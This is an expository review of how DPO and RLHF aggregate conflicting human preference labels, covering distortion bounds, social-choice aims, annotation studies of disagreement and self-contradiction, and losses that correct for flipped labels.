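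Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a result of this kind for annotators who always choose the response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry, and to any population with at least two types. They proved this by adding indifferent people to a population and scaling up everyone else's rewards to keep the average reward the same. As the indifferent share grows, the labels approach coin flips.

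More information about each choice can get round this. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each anonymous choice took. In its decision model, strong preferences lead to quick choices, so in the example above the small group would tend to choose b quickly while the large group hesitated. The paper derives an unbiased estimate of the average reward as a weighted average of response times. The estimate depends on the decision model being right, and on response times reflecting the strength of the preference more than, say, the length of the text.

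### Two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can make a partial correction if they know that two labels came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is.

Linked labels can distinguish the two groups of ten annotators described earlier, even though their pooled labels train the same model. In the first group, everyone picks a 70% of the time. In the second, seven people always pick a and three never do. The chance that a randomly chosen person picks a twice is 0.49 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. Subtracting the square of the vote share, 0.49, gives the variance of the choice probability across people, which is 0 in the first group and 0.21 in the second. A model trained on linked labels can estimate this variance even if few people label exactly the same pair twice.

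The correction then replaces DPO's predicted vote share, σ(m), with

σ(m) + (α/2) · σ″(m) · V

where V is the variance of the reward difference across annotators, σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and α sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has α = 0, and the derivation gives α = 1. In the summary example, the average reward of medium is 0.33 below that of short. Without the correction, that difference would imply a vote share of 42% for medium. With it, the prediction is 49%, much closer to the actual 50.3%. It is still below 50%, however, so a policy fitted with α = 1 would continue to rank medium first.

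The correction did better than DPO in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of annotator. DPO preferred compromise responses. With the correction, the policy already favoured the responses with the highest average reward at α = 1, and larger values of α brought it closer to the optimum.

### One label from every type

With a label from each type on every pair, a loss can be consistent, which here means that the policy converges on the best one for the average reward as the data grow. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one type chooses a over b are e raised to the power of its reward difference. Multiplying these odds across types gives the odds that all of them choose a rather than all choosing b, and the exponent is the sum of the reward differences. That sum is the number of types, n, times the average difference. Shirali and colleagues therefore use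 the loss

−log σ( n × m )

on pairs where all types agree, and zero on all others.

In the summary example, the differences between medium and short for the three types of annotator are 1, 1 and −3, which add up to −1. Short therefore wins 73% of the unanimous verdicts, although it loses the overall vote. But the three types agree on only 9% of these comparisons, and the loss function discards the rest.

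Keeping the unanimous pairs from an ordinary panel does not have this effect. If three annotators are drawn at random from the whole population, the odds of three votes for a rather than three for b are (p/(1 − p))³, where p is a's vote share. These odds favour the majority's response, so medium would stay ahead. The method works only if each panel contains one person of each type, so the developer must know the types.

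Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types of annotator, any consistent loss must ignore every pair on which the types disagree, provided the loss depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give them. A developer can avoid discarding these pairs by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their rewards and using the average to relabel the data for DPO, but this means training and storing several extra models.

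Shirali and colleagues tested the consistent loss on Llama-3-8B. They used prompts and response pairs from Anthropic's preference data, but replaced the labels with those of three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Ordinary DPO, with each pair labelled by one type chosen at random, ranked 67.4% of 17,104 test pairs in the same order as the average reward. The consistent loss ranked 71.7% correctly and did better with all five random seeds, by 1 to 9 percentage points. For separately trained reward models, the corresponding figures were 89.6% and 93.9%.

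The experiment kept all 160,800 training pairs because the simulated annotators relabelled each pair until all three agreed. Real annotators would label each pair once, and most pairs on which their types differ would drop out. With either loss, DPO was about 22 points behind a reward model trained on the same labels, a gap much larger than that between the two losses. In this set-up, pooling different types of annotator therefore caused less error than whatever put DPO behind the reward model.

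### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can be for users on average. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It is calculated for the population that makes this ratio largest, assuming unlimited labels. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

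The paper's bounds depend on a quantity it calls β, which is not the penalty coefficient. It measures how closely people's choices follow their own utilities. With k in its place to avoid confusion, a user prefers a to b with probability σ( k(u(a) − u(b)) ). If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. The proof uses populations like the 80–20 one above, in which every comparison splits 50–50 and a small group's strong preference cannot be detected from the votes.

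The table compares DPO with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in a head-to-head vote. In this analysis DPO and RLHF have the same distortion.

| Setting | DPO and RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the KL divergence | At most D²; at least about k when k is large | D |
| KL limit, the two responses in each pair drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with k | D |
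| KL limit, the two responses drawn in a correlated way | No upper bound | D |

At k = 4.6, D² is 5.5, so without a KL limit DPO is guaranteed to achieve at least 18% of the best possible average utility, and Nash learning at least 43%.

The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the dataset and the reference policy. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response c, which the reference policy almost never writes. Most people value c highly, a slightly and b not at all. A small minority values only b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because the minority chooses it. DPO therefore gives b a higher implied reward than a. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to c, so it settles on b, which only the minority values. With k = 10, a minority of one person in 2,200 is enough, and the average utility of a is 220 times that of b. With k = 4.6, the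 same construction needs a minority of 9%, and the average utility of a is only about twice that of b.

This construction therefore does moderate damage when annotators are as inconsistent as people usually are. The kind of mismatch it relies on is realistic, since developers often train on responses that other models wrote. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large DPO's distortion can be when the pairs come from the reference policy. All of their bounds are worst-case and apply to one prompt at a time, so they do not predict the loss for a typical dataset.

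### Average reward, the worst-off type or Borda count

The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences. A developer who pools labels and runs DPO is using Borda count, intentionally or not. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the developer should aim for.

Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average reward because, they say, other aims are not well defined. Adding a constant to all the rewards of one type of annotator doesn't change that type's choices, so it shouldn't change how responses are ranked either. They prove that if a response's score depends only on each type's reward for that response, weighted sums are essentially the only scores that meet this requirement. The average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally.

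Max-min, which picks the response whose lowest reward from any type is highest, fails the test. Suppose type 1 gives a and b rewards of 4 and 1, and type 2 gives them 0 and 2. The lowest reward is 0 for a and 1 for b, so max-min picks b. If we add 5 to both of type 2's rewards, the lowest reward becomes 4 for a and stays 1 for b, so max-min picks a. The average favours a by 0.5 in both cases.

But the proof does not cover every alternative. Borda count passes the test, as Shirali and colleagues acknowledge, and the proof does not apply to it because a response's score also depends on the other responses. A version of max-min can pass in a similar way if it compares each type's gain over a fixed baseline, such as that type's average reward under the reference policy, because the unknown constant then cancels. The choice of baseline is open to argument, but that is not a reason to rule out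 concern for the worst-off.

Averaging rewards across annotators also assumes that more consistent choices reflect stronger preferences, which labels cannot confirm. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 4 means that a person makes the same choice 98% of the time. Someone who mildly but consistently prefers short answers therefore has a larger reward difference than someone who cares a great deal but chooses erratically. Gölz and colleagues make the corresponding assumption explicit by giving every user the same k.

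The argument for max-min is that both other aims can sacrifice minorities. In the example of the offensive response, the average protected the 10% who gave it −10. Had they given it −3, the average would have favoured the offensive response by 0.6 to 0.5, but max-min, measured relative to the inoffensive response, would still have rejected it. Gölz and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who argue that RLHF may follow a majority and ignore a minority, and who train for the worst-off group instead. However, max-min can let a very small group with unusual tastes decide the outcome for everyone. Shirali and colleagues allow a milder alternative, in which a policymaker gives disadvantaged people more weight in the average.

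An advantage of Borda count is that even an extreme preference can move the result of a comparison by no more than one vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, which may be what a developer wants in a model for the general public. Siththaranjan and colleagues think Borda count gave too little weight to the students who needed the Pell Grant, but they also think it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. They add that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. An annotator who wants a to beat its main rival, b, can vote against b even when b is compared with something worse. Because of this, and because the result depends on the dataset's mix, Borda count is easier to defend when a developer adopts it deliberately, with a chosen set of alternatives, than when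 it results from whatever pairs the developer happened to collect.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A developer can then be cautious and judge responses by the low end of the range. They tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had been instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The labels did not record which instruction each annotator had followed. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Using the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 13% with one version of the method and 20% with another, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points. However, the impossibility results still apply to the method,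 and it gets its ranges by assuming a particular form for the distribution of rewards.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, rejects all three aims for most purposes. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a single model will suit the first group and fail the second. The odds formula supports this. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, a 60–40 vote gives the direct answer a probability of 98%. Gârbacea would let models adapt to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone.

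*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses a simple case to show the benefit of giving a model each user's group. If half of users want only a and the other half only b, no single policy for everyone can give them an average utility above 0.5, but a model given each user's half can reach 1. Brodkey and colleagues prove that a policy given each user's groups can meet the bound D for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. On people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 when the policy used group membership, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone.

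A model can personalise an answer only if it knows something about the user when it answers. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a single policy: the user's type may be unknown, and a shared standard can matter more than individual taste on questions of truth or safety.

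## Annotation studies: how often annotators disagree, and why

Annotators can disagree because some make mistakes or because they want different things. Researchers cannot tell which from the votes alone, so they have studied the annotators and the pairs of responses that annotators disagree on.

### How often annotators disagree

For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had previously published only merged labels. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). Annotators could prefer either response, clearly or slightly, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators, who rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a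 difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as a significant preference. Annotators for both datasets also judged narrower qualities, such as truthfulness in MultiPref and verbosity in HelpSteer2 (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025), but Zhang and colleagues used only the overall judgements.

Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if its annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs are diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. But strong disagreements, in which each response has at least one annotator who significantly prefers it, are more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

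Another measure, weighted kappa, compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that randomly matched labels would produce. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On MultiPref's five-point scale, "A clearly better" and "B clearly better" are four steps apart, so that disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one step. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so weighted disagreement was 73% of the chance level for MultiPref and 61% for HelpSteer2.

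These rates do not show why annotators disagree. Suppose each of four annotators independently picks the less popular response 12% of the time, whether through carelessness or because they prefer it. Their votes would then be split on 40% of pairs. With three annotators, the figure would be 32%, so the rate also depends on how many annotators label each pair.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the ten causes add up to about 160%.

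| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself as a server and the other prints a command prompt. | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, one response takes 356 words and the other 53. | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
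| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one response rejects the idea and the other lists some. | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Given a sum in garbled spelling, one response declines to evaluate it and the other offers an interpretation. | 4% | 4% |
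| Complying or refusing | A request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Asked for an algorithm from number theory, one response names the wrong one. | 14% | 24% |

Errors in the responses contributed to disagreement in only 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts contributed in more than 75%. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste or an underspecified prompt, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise.

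The evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators for their reasons. They agreed only moderately with one another, with an unweighted kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a figure such as 24% has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 12 points. They also classified only diverging pairs. Many pairs on which annotators agree must differ in length too, so a difference in length does not prove that it caused the disagreement. Still, it is hard to attribute a disagreement over two Jabberwocky recipes to annotator error.

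The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. In MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, annotators often disagreed about which of two kinds of refusal was better. The HelpSteer2 sample had no disagreements of this type.

Hate-speech labels provide a more direct test of carelessness, because annotators of the HateXplain dataset also highlighted the words that decided their choice of label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. When two annotators chose different labels, an average of 59% of the words highlighted by either were highlighted by both. When they chose the same label, the figure was 57%. This suggests that annotators who disagreed had read the same thing but set the boundary between offensive and hateful differently. However,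 a slur is easy to spot even when reading quickly, and judging a post differs from comparing two helpful answers.

### What reward models learn from divisive pairs

Dissenting labels limit the margin on the pair that received them, but for a new pair the model has to predict from the text whether annotators would disagree. To test whether reward models can do this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on majority votes or on each label as a separate example, and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

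The models' rewards for the two responses differed by about as much on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A model that detects disagreement should usually give a random diverging pair a smaller difference in reward than a random pair with agreement. The Bradley–Terry models did so only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Two large public reward models did so 49% and 40% of the time on MultiPref. A regression model trained on merged HelpSteer2 ratings separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they diverged. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34.

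Training on every label, including the dissenting ones, made the model less confident in general but did not teach it which pairs people disagree on. On MultiPref, the average probability that the model gave its favoured response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry model, so a policy trained on either version of the labels could favour one answer just as strongly on a new question that divides people. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, not policies.

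They did better with a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. It is trained on the whole distribution of labels, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. It picked out the diverging pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the ordinary models. An earlier version, following Siththaranjan and colleagues, ignored ties and the strength of preferences. It was slightly worse at detecting disagreement (55% and 57%) but much worse at predicting choices.

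With a widely used judging prompt, model judges also picked a winner about as often for diverging pairs in MultiPref (73.8%) as for agreed pairs (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who replaces a panel of annotators with one model judge therefore loses the record of how votes split, and the labels reflect the judge's preferences instead.

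### Who the annotators are

The annotators of both datasets were fluent in English, and those of HelpSteer2 all lived in the United States. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many about controversial subjects or personal values. They opened each conversation with their own prompt, received up to four responses from different models and rated each response from "terrible" to "perfect" on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

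In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the models changed with the people and the topic. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations on controversial subjects but not in those with no set theme. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings of the top ten models. The overall lack of consensus is clearer, since even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of getting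 the highest rating when it appeared with up to three others.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that choose one model for everybody. Small panels were more likely to choose a model with low average ratings, and panels drawn from one group tended to choose worse for everyone else. An all-male American panel, for example, did worse for the whole American sample than a representative panel of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants, however, chose models that suited the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-white participants less well.

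*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers wrote or edited three of the responses to vary along two dimensions from research on values, traditional versus secular and security versus self-expression. In all five countries the average person was near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. Recording only a person's country would therefore miss much of the disagreement.

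They then put the same prompts to 21 language models. The English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. Annotators cannot show a preference for a kind of response they are not offered, so a low rate of disagreement may mean that the responses were similar, not that the annotators had similar preferences. The disagreement rates for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 likewise apply only to the responses in those datasets.

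Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed that this affects training. They took prompts from PRISM, had a model judge pick whichever response better expressed one chosen value, and trained Llama models on its choices with DPO and other methods. With ordinary responses, the trained models expressed the value hardly more than the originals did. When the candidates came from a model told to write them together and represent diverse values, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals. The judge always applied a single value, so the experiment does not show how a policy behaves after training on people's conflicting votes. Other annotation studies do not show this either, because Kirk and colleagues trained no model and *Diverging Preferences* trained only reward models.

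The researchers built the Community Alignment dataset using the same method of generating candidate responses. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. If opinion is evenly divided, the vote share from ten annotators has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 25 for four annotators.

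### Length, formatting and other label biases

Labels that favour long answers can reflect a bias or a real preference. If 60% of annotators like detailed answers and 40% like short ones, the pooled labels favour length although nobody has made a mistake. The labels are biased only if annotators would choose differently with more care, for instance because they took length as a sign of quality without reading to the end. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pooled labels favour longer responses, but verbosity was also the most common cause of disagreement in both of their datasets. At least part of the effect of length therefore seems to come from differences in taste.

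Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of such features on people's scores in PRISM. Longer responses scored higher, as did those that contained a numbered list or ended with a question. Scores were lower for responses with line breaks or phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and lower still when the model refused to answer. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The researchers had told the models to keep responses to about 50 words to prevent length from dominating the ratings, so its effect could be larger elsewhere. The regression also cannot separate bias from taste, since a person may have good reason to dislike a refusal.

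Annotators might also favour responses that sound confident or agree with their own opinions. Neither the features that Kirk and colleagues report nor the ten causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* isolate these effects, so these studies don't estimate their size.

### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a label often does not record a preference, contrary to the assumption so far. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In their account, some responses are non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative although they have no opinion. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings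 to mind. Others still come from faults in the measurement, such as a confusing task.

Most preference datasets can't be used to measure how often annotators contradict themselves, because the same person rarely judges the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two exceptions, which contain repeated or similar items. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart, but for the median annotator the share was 56%. These figures are too far apart for either to be a safe estimate.

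One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 contradictions in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes, 32% to constructed preferences and 9% to measurement faults, and considered one case a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages do not show how common each kind is among all labels.

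This evidence is also hard to apply to DPO. PRISM participants rated each response alongside others, so the same greeting might deserve 100 next to three poor responses and 10 next to three excellent ones. DPO uses only the order of two responses, and that order can stay the same when both scores change. A direct test would show people the same pair twice and count how often they reverse their choice.

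The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. They judged that the two prompts in three of the pairs had the same meaning, and 17% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

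Annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency does not simply average out. Part of the effect may simply arise because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency would tend to keep the strictest annotators. The paper leaves open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

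The contradictions persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks, so inattention probably does not fully explain them. Ghafouri and colleagues also question whether a statistical model of annotator error could account for these contradictions. They accept that someone who chooses a over b in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, but they object to treating someone who has no opinion, or who reacts to the wording, in the same way. Repeating questions would not catch every problem, because two annotators can each answer consistently even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

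These findings make it less certain that disagreement is mostly a matter of taste. Two annotators may disagree about an answer's length because each has a settled preference, or because neither does and they happened to notice different things. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by reading the responses, but they might be able to by asking the same annotators to judge them again.

### When both responses are acceptable

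A stable choice can also leave out something important. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so both answers are defensible. An annotator who has to choose one marks the other as worse, even if they would have accepted either.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each response separately. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had majority support, meaning that two or more of the three judges accepted them. Picking one winner per prompt also exaggerated the gap between positions A and C. Responses in position A won on 57 prompts and those in position C on 14, although they had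 majority support on 79 and 73 prompts respectively.

The 79% mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and does not show that they agreed on which ones were good. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted each response at random with that probability, two or more would have had majority support on 80% of prompts. Their written reasons are better evidence that they accepted responses deliberately. For example, two of three participants accepted a losing response about the use of Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice. Chua and colleagues present the study as a demonstration that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is in Malaysia.

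Two responses can both be acceptable without being equally good, and a mild preference between them is still useful for training. But a label that records only the choice doesn't show how strong the preference was. Three annotators who would accept either date but slightly prefer 1957 produce the same three rows as three who think 1963 is wrong. When annotators can decline to choose, they often do. In *ResponseRank*'s version of the MultiPref data, 26% of the labels are ties.

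## Experiments with corrupted or biased labels

Nobody knows for certain which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so researchers who study label noise add errors deliberately. They start from a dataset whose labels they treat as correct, swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs, and train on the altered dataset. Because they set this share, called the flip rate, they can measure how much harm a known amount of noise does and how much of that harm a modified loss prevents.

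Some experiments compare the trained policy with one trained on the clean labels, to measure how much the noise harms performance. Others compare a modified method with ordinary DPO trained on the same corrupted labels. In these comparisons, the modified method's win rate can rise with the flip rate simply because ordinary DPO gets worse.

Experiments that flip labels assume that each pair has a correct answer. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite noise rates of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers' labels. But they count any disagreement with a ground truth, such as an expert's choice, as noise, so these rates may include differences of taste. Flip experiments show what happens when annotators make mistakes, but provide little evidence about what happens when their preferences differ.

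### What random flips do to a vote share

Suppose a share p of careful labels favours response a, and each label has a chance η of coming out reversed. The share that the dataset records is then

q = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η

If one response is preferred with probability p = 0.90 and each label is flipped with probability η = 0.20, the observed labels favour that response with probability q = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The odds in its favour fall from 9 to about 2.8. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the best policy under the DPO loss reproduces q instead of p. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the corresponding margin, log(q/(1 − q)), which in this example falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At β = 0.1, the multiplier on the reference model's odds falls from about 3.5 billion to about 35,000.

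Random flips at a rate below 50% pull every vote share towards one half but never past it. With unlimited labels, the policy would still move towards the right response in every pair, but less strongly. Flips also make the optimal margin finite for unanimous pairs. If p = 1 and η = 0.20, the recorded share is 0.80 and the optimal margin is 1.39.

### How far win rates fall

Gao and colleagues made an early measurement of how much flipped labels hurt performance when data is limited, as it is in practice. They trained T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters and is small by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users as an assistant. They used scores from a reward model with 11 billion parameters both to set the correct label for each training pair and to evaluate the results. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's response scored higher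 than the reference policy's.

Adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The paper's abstract gives the 30-point drop without the range of noise rates it applies to, which makes DPO look more fragile than it was at ordinary noise rates. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy beat the reference policy on more than half of the prompts. With 50% wrong, the labels contained no information and training made the policy worse.

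Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label noise: errors that were equally likely on every pair, errors that were more common when the two responses had similar rewards, and errors from labelling with an imperfect copy of the reward model. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in reward helped when the errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though the threshold that worked well removed more than half of the data. It did not help with random errors, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so a developer with an ordinary reward model would probably gain less. A stronger KL penalty did not help with any kind of noise.

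The steepening drop fits a theoretical result in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). For a simplified policy trained with a loss that corrects for flipped labels, the paper shows that reaching a given quality takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs as with clean labels, where η is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li) analyses training that stops after a finite number of steps, and also relates the damage to both the number of samples and the noise rate.

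The formula can also help a developer decide how to allocate 30,000 labels. If each annotator errs at random 20% of the time, the majority vote of three annotators is wrong 10.4% of the time. Under the formula, 10,000 pairs with three labels each are equivalent to about 6,300 clean pairs, while 30,000 pairs with one label each are equivalent to about 10,800. If random error were the only problem and extra prompts cost nothing, the developer should label more pairs instead of collecting more labels per pair. Several labels per pair are still needed to see where people disagree.

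### Corrections that assume a flip rate

Eric Mitchell, one of the creators of DPO, proposed label-smoothed DPO in a note in 2023. It is the method introduced earlier as conservative DPO. The developer picks an assumed flip rate, ε, and the loss for a pair becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the optimal margin for a pair with a single label is log 9, or 2.20, whereas ordinary DPO has no finite optimum. Smoothing therefore limits how confidently the policy can memorise a wrong label. It does not undo the effect of flips, because smoothing a label has the same average effect as flipping it with probability ε. If flips have already reduced a vote share from 0.90 to 0.74, smoothing with ε = 0.2 reduces it further, to 0.64.

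Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

loss = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO adjusts the DPO loss using an assumed label flip rate, ε. If ε equals the true flip rate, the average of the adjusted loss over the random flips is exactly the DPO loss on clean labels. For a recorded vote share of 0.74, the odds that minimise the adjusted loss are (0.74 − ε)/(0.26 − ε). With ε = 0.2 this is 0.54/0.06 = 9, which equals the odds before the flips.

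A wrong guess for the flip rate ε can badly distort the preference the policy learns. With a recorded vote share of 0.74, ε = 0.1 gives odds of 4, ε = 0.25 gives odds of 49, and from 0.26 upwards there is no finite optimum. The votes alone are not enough to determine ε, because a share of 0.74 could come from a 90% preference with 20% flips or from a true 74% preference with none. If the true preference is 74%, robust DPO with ε = 0.2 trains the policy as if only 10% of people preferred b, when 26% do. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation, which finds the value that works best but does not separate mistakes from minority tastes.

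Robust DPO also has a problem when each pair has only one label. It weights each row's gradient by DPO's own weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), and this added term is 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. The term does not shrink as the margin grows, so the loss on a single row has no minimum. Robust DPO therefore gives every label, including the wrong ones, more weight than DPO does, and relies on the correct labels to outnumber the wrong ones.

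In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward from a sentiment classifier was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for label-smoothed DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. This is a favourable test, because the task is simple and the researchers set the flip rate themselves. The differences were smaller for Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, with ε = 0.1. Robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label-smoothed DPO.

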